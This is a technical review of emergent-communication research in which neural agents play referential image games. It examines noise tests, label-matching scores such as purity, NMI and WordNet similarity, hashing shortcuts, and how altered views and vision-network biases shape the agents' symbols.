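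The different-image game was much harder. Only 19 of 100 runs reached the researchers' threshold for success, an average reward of 80%. In those runs, the agents' RSA score with each other was 0.90, and their scores with the input were 0.40 for the sender and 0.37 for the receiver. Photographs of the same kind again became less alike, but the drop was smaller, from 1.94 to 1.07 standard deviations. Similarity for the broader classes rose from 0.61 to 0.75.

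The next table shows how often the agents from the best run of each game found the target. Chance level is 50% throughout.

| Game used in training | Test with same images | Test with different images | Test with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same images | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different images | 98% | 83% | 87% |

The agents hardly needed photographs. Bouchacourt and Baroni take this as a sign that the agents "haven't extracted any concept-level information" during training, such as features for recognising a dog or a chair.

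In a further test, the researchers drew 1,000 pairs of noise inputs and showed each pair to the sender twice, switching which input was the target. The sender's preferred symbol changed for more than 99% of the pairs. The researchers conclude that the sender compares the two inputs rather than describing the target alone.

That conclusion isn't obvious, because a sender that ignores the distractor would also change its symbol often. With 100 symbols, it could do so for up to 99% of the pairs, and the reported result is just above this limit. The margin is probably wider in practice, since a sender of this type in the 2016 experiments, with the same kind of input and 100 available symbols, used only 38. That would put the limit at about 97%. So the evidence favours the view that the sender makes a comparison, but we can't tell from it what the sender compares.

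### A newer vision network and a penalty for drifting

*The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* repeated the measurements six years later with DinoV2, a more recent vision network. The agents learned to communicate about everyday photographs from the MS COCO collection, with distractors from the same category as the target. As before, the sender's and receiver's representations became more similar to each other and less similar to the input. This held for 42 combinations of vocabulary size and message length, and with other vision networks. Similarity to the input fell less with larger vocabularies, perhaps because the agents had less need to compress the input.

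These agents also did better than chance on noise. This adds to the 2018 result because the sender here saw only the target. It could not send a symbol for "the brighter one", so its messages must have carried information about the individual noise input.

The paper also casts doubt on topographic similarity, a common measure of how language-like a code is. It is the usual test of whether a code is compositional, meaning that the parts of a message contribute to the meaning of the whole, as in "red circle". Topographic similarity works much like RSA but correlates distances between inputs with distances between messages, so it is high when similar inputs get similar messages.

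In the standard game, topographic similarity was strongly correlated with the RSA score between sender and receiver (r = 0.838). The researchers suspect that topographic similarity partly measures how far the two agents have converged. The receiver has access to the sender's representations only through the messages, and well-ordered messages would make those representations easier to match. The correlation cannot confirm this explanation. But agents can converge on representations that have little to do with what a picture shows, so a high compositionality score is weak evidence that people would find the concepts familiar.

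The researchers then tried to prevent the drift. They added a penalty to the training objective:

L = (1 − RSA between sender and receiver) + (1 − RSA between sender and input) + (1 − RSA between receiver and input)

The penalty is zero when all three scores are 1. For the same-image agents of 2018, it would be 0.02 + 0.67 + 0.67 = 1.36. The two terms for the input make up almost all of that, so rewarding agreement between the agents would not have been enough.

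As intended, the penalty kept the agents' representations close to the input and increased topographic similarity, while communication remained as successful as before. But the agents still did better than chance on noise. They also did not improve on a harder test with photographs from Winoground, a dataset of image pairs whose captions use the same words in a different order, such as a tree that smashed into a car and a car that smashed into a tree.

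The researchers tentatively explain the noise result by pointing out that sender and receiver also agreed more about noise when the penalty was applied (an average RSA score of 0.543, compared with 0.428 without it). This could help the receiver understand a message about noise, but it doesn't explain why messages carry information about noise.

A simpler reason may be that the penalty rewards agents for preserving the similarities in the input but does not punish them for keeping low-level detail. An agent that copied the input exactly would fully satisfy its share of the penalty while preserving every difference between two noise inputs. The penalty also applies only to the representations of images, and the game determines the choice of messages. An agent can therefore represent avocados as similar and still choose its symbols by a feature unrelated to avocados.

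Drift from the input and success on noise need separate explanations, because the penalty removed the drift but the agents still succeeded on noise. The two appeared together in the 2018 experiments, so it was natural to treat them as symptoms of one problem.

### What success on noise leaves open

The agents' success on noise shows that a code can carry information unrelated to depicted objects. The code may still carry information about objects when the agents look at real photographs.

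Bouchacourt and Baroni's results show that agents can succeed on noise while their symbols also carry information about kinds of object. The agents trained on different images scored 87% on noise, but they also scored 83% when sender and receiver saw different photographs of the same kinds of object. For that to work, the sender's symbol must have reflected something that photographs of the same kind of object tend to share. Even the agents trained on identical images scored 72% on this test, well above the 50% expected from guessing. What the photographs shared may have been as superficial as the blue in pictures of dolphins, so these scores don't establish that the agents had concepts.

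A comparison based on a real concept could also work on noise inputs. Suppose a sender scores each input with a weighted sum of its 4,096 numbers, and for photographs this score measures how much the picture looks like an animal. The sender emits one symbol if the target has the higher score and another if it has the lower. The receiver computes nearly the same score and picks the higher-scoring or lower-scoring input, depending on the symbol.

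These agents also score lists of random numbers, and two lists almost never get exactly the same score. The sender's symbol indicates whether the target has the higher or lower score, so it always changes if the experimenter makes the other list the target. The receiver usually ranks the two lists the same way. The agents' accuracy on noise depends only on the angle between the sender's weights and the receiver's, and equals 1 minus the angle divided by 180 degrees. An angle of nine degrees gives 95%.

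The real agents are more complicated and use more symbols, but this simple pair reproduces both noise results with a code that means "the more animal-like one". The noise test therefore adds less to the case than its striking numbers make it seem. The finding about similarities is evidence against such a code in the 2018 agents, since agents with a good sense of what an animal is would have little reason to represent two avocados as dissimilar.

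The argument works because the noise replaced the output of the recognition network, where a single number may already stand for something like fur. Dessì and colleagues ran a stricter test, using pictures made of random pixels and agents whose vision networks were trained from scratch. Among agents trained on unaltered photographs, those with separate vision networks scored 43.4% on noise and those that shared one network scored 84.7%, compared with a chance level of about 0.8%. The researchers suspect that the agents were using something like the intensity of particular pixels.

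Yet these two pairs of agents had quite different codes. On real photographs, the symbols of the pair with separate networks were related to the kind of object shown at a level clearly above chance, while those of the pair with a shared network had no significant relation to it. Both pairs did far better than guessing on noise, so a good noise score did not show whether a code was related to object categories.

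Researchers differ in how strictly they read the 2018 result. Dessì and colleagues write that the code "(also)" denoted low-level features. The review *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023) says that agents can overfit to "inscrutable low-level relational properties", a phrase close to Bouchacourt and Baroni's own. Dessì and colleagues' more cautious reading fits the evidence better.

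Failure on noise is also ambiguous, because agents that cannot communicate about noise are not necessarily communicating about objects. Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023), in *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*, tested agents that used various existing vision networks and exchanged lists of 64 numbers instead of discrete symbols. All of them performed at chance level on noise. The researchers conclude only that the agents are "not just" communicating about low-level features.

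One of their examples shows why the caution is needed. They used another network to break the messages down into features and looked at the images that best matched each one. For one feature, these were black dogs of various breeds on white backgrounds, including one drawing, so "black dog" would be an easy label. In a collection of scenes, however, the best matches for the same feature were dark objects against white backgrounds, such as people in black clothes, and none were dogs. The researchers suggest that such features may combine simpler properties, such as the colours of foreground and background. A code can fail on noise and still contain this kind of shortcut.

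Agents may also fail for reasons mostly unrelated to their code. A vision network trained on photographs has never received anything like random pixels, and may produce much the same output for every noise picture. The sender would then have nothing to communicate, whatever its symbols meant. Dessì and colleagues, whose agents fell to chance level after training on altered images, say this result is not enough to conclude that the symbols have human-meaningful referents.

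### People and noise tested different agents

The human experiments and the noise results are about different agents. They therefore can't be combined to argue that, because the agents are only matching low-level features, people who read the symbols correctly 68% of the time must be reading in a meaning that isn't there.

The sender that people decoded had spent half its training naming objects. Bouchacourt and Baroni's senders trained only by playing the game, and nobody asked people to decode their symbols. The senders were otherwise quite similar, with the same basic architecture, the same kind of input and 100 available symbols, although the one in the human test played with photographs from a different collection.

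The naming task probably makes a big difference to Bouchacourt and Baroni's first finding. If the layer shared by both tasks had represented two avocados as opposites, it would have been harder for the sender to give them the same name, so training on names should have kept their representations closer together. This sender's representations may therefore have drifted much less from its input.

The agents' success on noise is more likely to carry over. The part of the sender that compares the two pictures comes after the shared layer and could still detect any difference between two inputs. The penalty experiment also suggests this, since agents whose representations stayed close to the input still did better than chance on noise. But this is a guess, because Lazaridou and colleagues did not run this test.

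No study appears to have tested the same agents both with people and with noise images. Tucker and colleagues tested people, but added noise to the messages rather than the pictures. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* reports human scores for GPT-4o's messages, but no comparable test on noise images. The game with the lost child had no pictures to replace with noise. Dessì and colleagues ran the noise test but left it to future experiments to determine whether their agents' code is clear enough for people to work with. Mahaut and colleagues interpreted their agents' messages by inspecting pictures themselves, which doesn't test whether people can use a message to choose a target.

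The 68% therefore doesn't refute Bouchacourt and Baroni, whose agents never learned any names. The 95% and 87% also don't explain how people reached 68%, because the sender those people were decoding may have relied on different features.

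## Comparing symbols with human category labels

Image collections usually come with human labels, so researchers can check how well a sender's symbols match human categories without asking anyone to decode the symbols. They record the symbol for each photograph, group the photographs by symbol, and compare the groups with the labels. The scores only measure how often symbols and labels occur together, so a good match does not establish a shared concept.

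### Scoring ten photographs

Take the invented sender that emits symbol 7 when the background is green and symbol 3 when it is not. Suppose it sees five animals and five vehicles:

| | Cow | Horse | Lorry | Tractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol 7 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Symbol 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Purity is the simplest score. Each symbol gets the label that is most common among its photographs, and purity is the share of photographs that have their symbol's label. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of clustering*, a page from an online textbook, gives the formula, which in simplified notation is:

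purity = (1/N) Σₖ maxⱼ nₖⱼ

Here N is the number of photographs and nₖⱼ is the number with symbol k and label j. With the labels "animal" and "vehicle", symbol 7 has four animals and symbol 3 has four vehicles, so purity is (4 + 4)/10 = 80%. With the four finer labels it is (2 + 3)/10 = 50%.

Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much the symbol tells us about the label:

I = Σ P(s, l) log₂[P(s, l) / (P(s)P(l))]

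NMI = I / [(H(S) + H(L))/2]

The sum runs over all combinations of symbol s and label l. The entropy H = −Σ P log₂ P measures, in bits, how uncertain we are about the symbol or the label. NMI is 0 if symbols and labels are independent and 1 if each determines the other. In the example, with two labels, both entropies are 1 bit and I = 0.8 × log₂ 1.6 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.4 = 0.28 bits, so NMI is also 0.28.

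Neither score reflects how different two labels are, so a symbol that mixes cows with horses scores no better than one that mixes cows with lorries. Dessì and colleagues therefore added a score based on WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy of "is a" relations. For each pair of photographs that share a symbol, they measured the similarity of the labels by the shortest path between them in the hierarchy, then averaged the results. Similarity is usually calculated as 1/(1 + d), where d is the number of steps in the path. Suppose that cow and horse come directly under "animal", lorry and tractor under "vehicle", and both groups under "thing". Two cows then score 1, a cow and a horse 1/3, and a cow and a lorry 1/5. The average for the sender's symbols is 0.45.

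The next table compares this sender with three others. The last row gives the average over all ways of splitting the photographs into two groups of five.

| Code | Purity, two labels | Purity, four labels | NMI, two labels | WordNet similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green background or not | 80% | 50% | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Animal or vehicle | 100% | 60% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| A separate symbol for each photograph | 100% | 100% | 0.46 | no pairs |
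| Random split | 64% | 43% | 0.09 | 0.38 |

The sender that responds only to green backgrounds beats the random split on every score. With ten photographs this could easily be luck, since about one random split in five reaches a purity of at least 80%. But the advantage would remain with more data. In the larger invented collection, where 95% of the animals and 5% of the vehicles have green backgrounds, the same code has a purity of 95% and an NMI of 0.71.

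A coarse split also beats chance on finer labels. The animal-or-vehicle code has a purity of 60% with four labels, although it uses the same symbol for cows and horses. Two symbols can't score higher here, because purity counts only the images that have their symbol's most common label. A low purity may therefore result from having few symbols, even if the sender uses them consistently.

Conversely, a large number of symbols inflates purity. A code that gives every picture its own symbol, like a hash code, has a purity of 100% whatever the labels are. Stanford NLP recommends NMI to correct for this, because a code with many symbols has high entropy, which lowers the score. The correction is only partial, since the hash-like code in the table still scores higher than the green-background code.

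When there are many symbols, even randomly assigned ones can have a high NMI. Suppose that 50,000 photographs fall evenly into 1,000 classes and a sender picks one of 2,048 symbols at random for each photograph. Each symbol is then used for about 24 photographs, which can belong to at most 24 classes, so the symbol seems informative about the class. The NMI is about 0.51. These numbers of photographs, classes and symbols are roughly those of Dessì and colleagues, whose agents trained from scratch had significant scores between 0.50 and 0.58. Their chance level was probably lower than 0.51, because real senders use some symbols more than others. Still, such scores mean little unless they are compared with the scores of shuffled symbols, as Dessì and colleagues did.

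### Purity in the 2016 experiments

Lazaridou and colleagues computed purity for the 463 kinds of object in their photographs. They grouped the kinds by the symbol the sender used most often for each, then compared these groups with 20 broad categories, such as weapons and mammals. To find the chance level, they shuffled the symbols among the kinds of object.

The paper tests two types of sender. The "informed" sender has a built-in tendency to compare the two pictures feature by feature, which the "agnostic" sender lacks. The table shows results for the informed senders. The chance levels follow from the margins the paper reports.

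| Sender's input and training | Symbols available | Symbols used | Purity | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class scores | 100 | 58 | 46% | 19% |
| 4,096 features | 100 | 38 | 41% | 18% |
| Class scores | 10 | 10 | 35% | 17% |
| 4,096 features | 10 | 10 | 32% | 15% |
| 4,096 features, also trained to name objects | 100 | 88 | 70% | 33% |

The best sender trained only on the game reached 46%, 27 points above chance. The sender that also learned names reached 70%, but it used 88 symbols, which raised the chance level, so its margin over chance was only ten points larger.

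Lazaridou and colleagues expected the different-image game to increase purity, and they report a small increase. With 100 available symbols, the informed sender's purity rose from 41% to 45%, but its margin over chance fell from 23 to 21 points. With ten symbols, both figures rose slightly. So the evidence that this game made the symbols more conceptual is mixed.

Using each kind's most frequent symbol also hides a lot of variation. For example, a sender might compare brightness. A bathtub is usually brighter than the other object, so the symbol for "brighter" becomes the symbol for bathtubs, even if the sender uses the other symbol in a third of the rounds with bathtubs. If objects in the same category tend to be similarly bright in photographs, purity will exceed chance.

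Four agnostic senders used only two symbols and had purities of 19% to 21%. After inspecting the symbols, Lazaridou and colleagues describe them as a noisy "living-vs-non-living" division, which they point out psychologists consider the most basic in human semantic knowledge. Purity can't test this description because it compares the symbols with 20 categories, so even a perfect division into living and non-living things would have a low purity. Comparing the symbols with just the two labels "living" and "non-living" would have been a better test, although a sender that responds to natural backgrounds might also have passed it.

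The paper reports that all four of these senders are 15 points above chance, which cannot be correct. A purity of 21% with two symbols requires two categories that together contain at least 21% of the objects, so the larger one must contain at least 10.5%. Even a random assignment of symbols has a purity at least as high as the share of the largest category, so the chance level is at least 10.5% and the margin at most 10.5 points. Perhaps 15% is the chance level itself, which would make the margins four to six points. This would fit the two-symbol sender in the game with different photographs, whose purity of 23% was seven points above chance, implying a chance level of 16%.

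### Human labels in the agents' input

Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the symbols capture "general conceptual properties" of objects rather than low-level visual ones. The informed senders' purities support this to some extent, because brightness alone seems unlikely to produce a margin of 27 points over 20 categories.

But the agents may not have formed these concepts themselves. VGG, the recognition network that supplied their input, was trained on photographs labelled by people. The sender with a purity of 46% received this network's final output, 1,000 scores, one for each object name in its training labels. A photograph of a rifle reached the sender as a high score for "rifle" and perhaps lower scores for other weapons. The sender only had to preserve some of this structure to get a good purity. Dessì and colleagues make the same objection to several early experiments, which they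 say "de facto" relied on large amounts of human annotation.

The two readings are compatible if we only want to know what information the symbols carry, since information about categories is useful for reading a code even if it came from VGG. The objection matters if we want to know whether the game leads agents to concepts like ours. Bouchacourt and Baroni's measurements suggest that it leads them away from such concepts, because their agents' representations of objects of the same kind became less alike during training. The purities may reflect what remained of VGG's categories after the agents had lost much of them.

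*The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* tests how much a pre-trained network contributes. Agents played with small photographs from ten classes, and the receiver ranked 128 candidates by how well they fitted the message. The researchers measured the average rank of the candidates from the target's class, which would be about 60 if messages only identified individual pictures and 7.35 if they fully captured the class.

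| Vision network | Target found | Average rank of target's class |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human labels, then fixed | 90% | 46.3 |
| Random weights, then fixed | 93% | 51.7 |
| Trained only through the game | 94% | 57.1 |

*The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* concludes that the network trained on human labels produced the messages most closely related to class. Agents that learned to see only through the game were more successful at it, but their messages had hardly any relation to class. This supports the view that pre-training is a source of label structure in emergent codes.

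The network with random weights had learned nothing, yet its messages were more closely related to class than those of the network trained through the game. This is probably because pictures of the same class have similar colours, shapes and backgrounds, and even a random network partly preserves these similarities. Messages can therefore match human labels even if the agents have no concepts and were trained without labels. However, the match was weak in all three cases, and even with the pre-trained network the average rank was much closer to 60 than to 7.

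### Which distinctions the distractors require

The reward favours only distinctions that help separate the target from the distractors. In the 2016 game, any feature that varies between kinds of object is useful. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* makes this explicit for a game with coloured shapes. The distractors always show other objects, so the agents need the attributes that define an object. The design of the game may therefore be enough to explain a code that matches the objects.

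Agents may drop a distinction from their code if it rarely helps. Dessí, Crepaldi and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Focus on What's Informative and Ignore What's not*, using objects described by five attributes, each with four possible values. The sender saw one object and sent one symbol, and the receiver chose between that object and a distractor. In one environment, all values were equally common. In the other, the first attribute had the same value in 75% of objects, and its other three values appeared in 15%, 5% and 5%.

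Two random objects differ on an attribute with equally common values 75% of the time. For the skewed attribute, this falls to 1 − (0.75² + 0.15² + 0.05² + 0.05²) = 41%, so naming its value is much less useful. Averaged over about 1,000 runs, the results were as follows:

| Environment | Accuracy | Information about first attribute | Information about each other attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| All values equally common | 98.6% | 0.62 bits | 0.60–0.61 bits |
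| First attribute skewed | 98.5% | 0.07 bits | 0.76–0.84 bits |

When the first attribute's values were skewed, the agents learned to ignore it and encoded more about the others, with almost no change in accuracy. A skewed attribute has less information to convey, but this explains only part of the drop in information about it. The share of the possible information that the code carried also fell, from 31% when the values were equally common to 6% when they were skewed.

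In each run, the code represented about three of the five attributes much better than the other two, and which three varied between runs. Three attributes are almost always enough to tell two random objects apart, because the objects match on all three only once in 64 times. A receiver that knows the three values and guesses when they match will be right 99.2% of the time, slightly more often than the real agents. The agents' accuracy therefore doesn't show which attributes the symbols describe.

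The skewed values affected both targets and distractors, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the distractors. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* used photographs and changed only how the distractors were chosen. The researchers translated the agents' messages into English and compared the translations with captions written by people, using BLEU, a score for overlapping word sequences. The BLEU score was highest (9.2) when the distractors came from different categories than the target. It was 6.9 with random distractors and 6.1 with distractors from the same broad group as the target, such as other animals.

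This fits the idea that agents describe the main object when it separates the target from the distractors. But when the distractors came from the target's own category, the BLEU score was 7.4, no worse than with random distractors, even though "giraffe" doesn't help pick out one giraffe photograph among ten. The agents may have described other things in the scene, which captions also mention.

Distractors also affect the measured success of a finished code. Omoto and Taniguchi (2026), in *EmCom-Diffusion*, tested one listener on the same messages with different sets of 32 candidates. The listener found the target 98.8% of the time when the distractors were random photographs, but only 71.4% when they were the photographs most similar to the target. The messages evidently lacked many finer details that the listener didn't need to tell the target from random photographs.

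### Extracting rules automatically

With messages of several symbols, researchers would like to know which part of the message stands for which property. Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, present an algorithm that looks for such rules in four steps:

1. Group the images by the value of one attribute, such as shape, and collect the messages for each group.
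2. Within each group, find the positions in the message where the symbol is always the same.
3. If several positions vary together, treat them as one combination.
4. Discard positions that have the same symbol in all groups, since they distinguish nothing.

The algorithm also accepts "hyperattributes", which people derive from the basic attributes. One set of pictures showed two simple shapes, such as squares and circles, filled or in outline. In one code, seven of the ten positions never changed. The other three indicated, among other things, whether both shapes were filled, even when the code did not indicate which shape was the square and which was the circle. The algorithm found no sign that the messages encoded the shapes' relative position.

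"Filled" is a useful description of the code, but the sender may be responding to something else. Filled shapes also contain more dark pixels than outlines, so a sender that measured the amount of black could follow the same rule. People chose to look for "filled" and didn't test "amount of black" as an alternative. Testing the sender on small filled shapes and large outlines with thick lines would distinguish the two explanations.

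The second set contained cropped photographs of people, animals and round objects. Agents found the target about 95% of the time, although photographs with similar attributes did not tend to get similar messages (topographic similarity was close to zero). The algorithm extracted 12 to 25 rules for each sender. For one sender, a whole message corresponded to the activity "skateboarding". Vanderplaetse and colleagues see this as a holistic code, in which each message stands for a single concept, and acknowledge that their method may struggle with such codes. Skateboarding photographs also have typical poses and backgrounds, so we can't tell from the rule whether the sender uses the activity, the pose or the background.

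*Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025) describes another algorithm, which builds an inventory of message parts and their meanings. Such methods can find associations that a person inspecting hundreds of messages would miss. A reliable association shows that a symbol and a label occur together in the data tested, which is shared meaning in sense (a). Showing shared meaning in sense (b) would also require separating items in the data, and the researchers would have to enter the rival properties as attributes too.

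Failing to find a match is also inconclusive. Dessì and colleagues found symbols that seemed to stand for birds on branches or dogs indoors. People can easily understand these categories, but a list of object names doesn't include them, so the sender gets little credit for them.

Omoto and Taniguchi train an image generator to redraw each photograph from the agents' message, then measure how similar the two pictures are, so they don't need a list of labels. On one measure of similarity, the agents' messages scored 0.25, compared with 0.02 for random symbols and 0.44 for human captions. The messages therefore carry visual information that the generator can recover without the original receiver. But the method does not yet show whether that information concerns objects, layout or texture. If symbol 7 means only "green background" and most green backgrounds in the training photographs have a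 cow in front of them, the generator will learn to draw the cow as well.

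## Training agents so that pixel matching no longer works

Researchers apply label scores and noise tests to agents that have finished training. They can also alter the pictures, vision network or task used in training and see how this affects the symbols. Most of these experiments try to stop the agents from hashing, which means giving each image a code that identifies it without describing it.

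### How to hash a photograph

A simple hash requires no learning. It compares the pixels at eleven fixed positions with the picture's average brightness, and records 1 for each brighter pixel and 0 for each darker one. The eleven digits make one of 2¹¹ = 2,048 codes. The sender sends the target's code, and the receiver works out the code of every candidate and picks the one that matches. Two photographs of the same cow may get quite different codes, and a photograph of a cow may get the same code as one of a telephone.

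Such a code works very well in a large game. If a sender that sees only the target has K equally common codes, and the experimenter draws n candidates independently, the best possible accuracy is:

(K/n) × [1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ]

With two candidates, this is the ceiling of 1 − 1/(2K) derived earlier. With 128 candidates and 2,048 codes, it is 97%.

A sender that names objects can do almost as well as one that hashes, if it has enough names. With 1,000 equally common object classes, perfect naming gives 94% accuracy, but with ten it gives only 8%, so hashing has a much larger advantage when there are few classes.

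The pixel hash works on random noise too, since noise also has brighter and darker pixels. But it fails if the receiver sees a slightly different crop of the target, because the eleven positions then fall on other parts of the scene. Researchers can therefore discourage hashing by cropping the receiver's image differently.

### Changing the pictures and the task

Mihai and Hare (2019), in *Avoiding hashing and encouraging visual semantics in referential emergent language games*, call hashing an optimal "if very unhuman" way to play. Their agents played the game from the previous section, with ten classes of picture and 128 candidates. Messages had up to five symbols from a vocabulary of 100, which allows more than nine billion messages. Naming the class would seldom have identified the right picture, so the agents had to send something more specific. A person might have added a car's colour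 and the angle of view.

The average rank of the candidates from the target's class again measures how much class information the messages carry. It would be about 60 for pure hashing and 7.35 for perfect class information. Mihai and Hare also counted how many of the receiver's five best guesses came from the target's class.

For the count, the paper gives 5 as the value for perfect class information and 1 for pure hashing. The hashing value should be about 1.4, because four randomly chosen pictures would include another 0.4 from the target's class on average. Agents whose vision network learned only through the unaltered game scored 1.5, so their messages were very close to pure hashing on this measure.

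The 2019 results come from one trained pair of agents per condition. The longer 2021 paper, *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games*, averages seven runs in its main comparisons. In 2019, a vision network with random weights beat one trained through the game by 95% to 89%, but with the additional runs in 2021 their scores were nearly equal. In both papers, the random network's messages were more closely related to class than the trained network's.

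The next table shows the 2021 results for agents that trained their vision networks during the game.

| Change to the game | Target found | Average rank of target's class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 57.1 |
| Noise added to the sender's picture | 94% | 57.3 |
| Sender's picture rotated | 92% | 55.8 |
| Each agent's picture cropped and recoloured separately | 72% | 42.4 |
| Noise and rotation; sender also predicts the rotation | 72% | 42.9 |
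| The same, with self-supervised pre-training | 84% | 40.2 |
| Separate cropping and recolouring; sender also predicts the rotation | 53% | 37.2 |

Noise made no difference to the messages, perhaps because a hash can use averages over many pixels, where noise mostly cancels out. Rotation helped slightly. In both cases only the sender's picture changed, and the researchers note that the sender might have learned to undo the change.

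Cropping and recolouring the two agents' pictures separately prevents the agents from matching them by undoing a fixed change. The average rank fell to 42.4, about a third of the way from the value for pure hashing to the value for perfect class information. The lower accuracy can't explain this fall, since a message with no information would give an average rank of 64.5.

Having the sender predict the rotation had a similar effect. The task is meant to make the network recognise objects in order to tell which way up they should be, but finding the sky may often be enough. Because sky is more common behind aeroplanes than behind frogs, the messages could have become more closely related to class without the network recognising aeroplanes or frogs. Self-supervised pre-training, in which the vision network learned from altered pictures without human labels before the game, improved both accuracy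 and rank.

Even the best average rank, 37.2, is less than halfway to perfect class information. In that condition the target was among the receiver's five best guesses 92% of the time, compared with 36% if the messages had conveyed only the class, so the messages must have contained a lot of other information. This could be attributes such as colour, or a hash that survives cropping, such as one comparing the brightness of large regions. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* acknowledges that its measures can't distinguish between these, and suggests that the messages are probably somewhere between the two.

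### Two views of the same photograph

Dessì and colleagues trained agents on 1.3 million photographs from 1,000 classes, cropping and recolouring the images separately for the sender and the receiver. The sender saw one photograph and sent one of 2,048 symbols, and the receiver chose among 128 candidates. The agents could in principle succeed by naming the class. All vision networks started with random weights.

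Some pairs of agents trained on identical photographs. For the other pairs, software randomly cropped, recoloured and sometimes blurred each agent's copy. The two agents in a pair either shared a vision network or had separate ones. Unless noted otherwise, the tests used unaltered photographs.

| Training | Vision networks | Familiar classes | New classes | Noise | NMI | WordNet similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
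| Identical photographs | separate | 91.2% | 90.8% | 43.4% | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Identical photographs | shared | 92.8% | 92.7% | 84.7% | not significant | not significant |
| Different views | separate | 81.5% | 72.0% | 0.8% | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Different views | shared | 82.2% | 73.7% | 0.8% | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Chance level is 0.8%. The label scores are for familiar classes.

Training on different views lowered accuracy by about ten points but removed the agents' ability to communicate about noise. Agents trained on identical photographs could have reached 91% to 93% accuracy by naming classes, since perfect naming would give 94%. Their success on noise and their low label scores suggest that they mostly did not name classes. Doing so would also have earned the reward, which suggests that a pixel code is easier to learn than a thousand classes.

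Sharing a vision network made it much easier for the agents to communicate about noise. This makes sense because a shared network gives both agents the same features for any input, including noise. Separate networks only have to match on the kinds of picture that occur in training.

Another test provides better evidence than the noise test because its pictures still showed objects. Dessì and colleagues cropped and recoloured the test photographs too, again separately for each agent. Accuracy fell to 1.9% and 0.9% for the agents trained on identical photographs, while those trained on different views still found the target 65.6% and 64.4% of the time. Unfamiliar colours may explain part of the drop, but a cropped photograph of a dog usually still shows a dog, so a sender with a robust symbol for dogs should have done better than chance.

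The agents were also tested on classes that had not appeared in training, including eucalyptus trees, drawers and a fish called the yellowtail. The agents trained on identical photographs lost almost no accuracy on these classes, as we would expect from a hash, which works equally well for any kind of object. The agents trained on different views lost eight to ten points. This larger drop also suggests that their code depends more on what the pictures show.

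The label scores improved but remained modest. An NMI of 0.58 is not far above the roughly 0.5 that random symbols could reach. If all pairs of photographs with the same symbol were equally similar, a WordNet similarity of 0.18 would mean their labels were four or five steps apart in the hierarchy, compared with eleven or twelve for 0.08.

It is also unclear how much communication contributed to these scores. For comparison, the researchers used SimCLR, which trains a vision network to match two altered views of the same photograph, without any symbols. Sorting its outputs into 2,048 clusters gave an NMI of 0.59 and a WordNet similarity of 0.18, almost the same as the best agents. The symbols' relation to human labels may therefore come mainly from learning to match views.

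The researchers repeated only one of the four conditions, the one with different views and separate networks, from different random starting points. Its accuracy hardly varied (81.1% to 81.6% over five runs). The difference between 43.4% and 84.7% on noise is based on a single run for each figure.

Dessì and colleagues also trained the "informed" sender from the 2016 experiments in their larger game, with a newer recognition network trained on human labels. The agents were at chance on noise when trained without altered views, and scored 3.6%, slightly above chance, when trained with them. In both cases they found the target in only about 30% of ordinary rounds. So agents can fail on noise without altered views, and training with altered views doesn't guarantee that they will. Dessì and colleagues leave the reasons to future work.

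### Birds on branches and things that glow in the dark

Dessì and colleagues randomly sampled photographs for the nine most frequent symbols of the sender with different views and a separate network. The birds on branches and dogs indoors mentioned earlier come from this sample. Some of the other themes were looser, such as objects that glow in the dark or human artefacts with simple flat shapes. The sender's three most frequent symbols had the same themes when it used them for photographs of new classes.

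These symbols are easier to describe than a pixel hash, but nine is a small sample. The most frequent symbol occurred 135 times among about 50,000 photographs, so all nine together cover at most 1,215 photographs, or 2.4%. The typical symbol occurred about ten times, and we don't know whether people could find a theme in most of these less frequent symbols.

The themes also mix objects with their surroundings. For one of the nine symbols, the researchers removed photographs of people before drawing the sample. These made up a quarter of the symbol's photographs, and most showed people against dark backgrounds, which the researchers say fitted the symbol's theme. A person who read this symbol as the name of an object would have misunderstood it.

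Giving the agents different views of an image removes only the shortcuts that the alterations disrupt. In the invented example of symbol 7, recolouring would make the proportion of green pixels an unreliable signal but leave the meadow's texture intact, so a category shortcut based on meadows would survive. Cropping may even encourage this shortcut, because one agent may get the cow's head and the other its hindquarters, while both crops contain grass.

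Dessì and colleagues don't claim to have solved this problem. They turned to labels because they did not consider failure on noise sufficient, and they did not test whether the code is useful to people. Their title calls the communication "interpretable", but the paper usually says "partially interpretable", which describes the evidence better.

### The vision network's biases

When pixel matching fails, agents can still choose among many features that both can recognise. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* shows that this choice depends partly on what their vision networks represent as similar.

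The pictures showed 64 kinds of object, defined by four colours, four sizes and four shapes. The sender and receiver could see the same kind of object at different angles and against different walls, so comparing pixels was unreliable. Messages had three symbols from a vocabulary of four, which allows 64 messages, enough for one per kind. But there were only two distractors, so the agents could do well without using every message.

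The researchers gave the vision networks biases before the game started. Normally, a network learning to classify a tiny red cube gets a training target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other 63. To create a colour bias, they set the target to 0.4 for the correct class and divided the remaining 0.6 equally among the 15 other red classes, giving each 0.04. The network then learned to represent red objects as similar. They created size and shape biases the same way.

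The researchers measured how much information the messages carried about an attribute with the score 1 − H(attribute | message)/H(attribute). The score is 0 if the message gives no information about the attribute and 1 if it fully determines the attribute's value. When both agents had the same bias, the average score was 0.87 for the attribute favoured by the bias and 0.47 for the others. The game was the same in every case, so the difference came from the vision networks.

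The sender's bias had more effect than the receiver's. When only the sender was biased, scores differed from those of two biased agents by 0.10 on average, compared with 0.19 when only the receiver was biased. This matters for human decoding because a person who takes the receiver's place has to interpret a code that mostly reflects how the sender sees.

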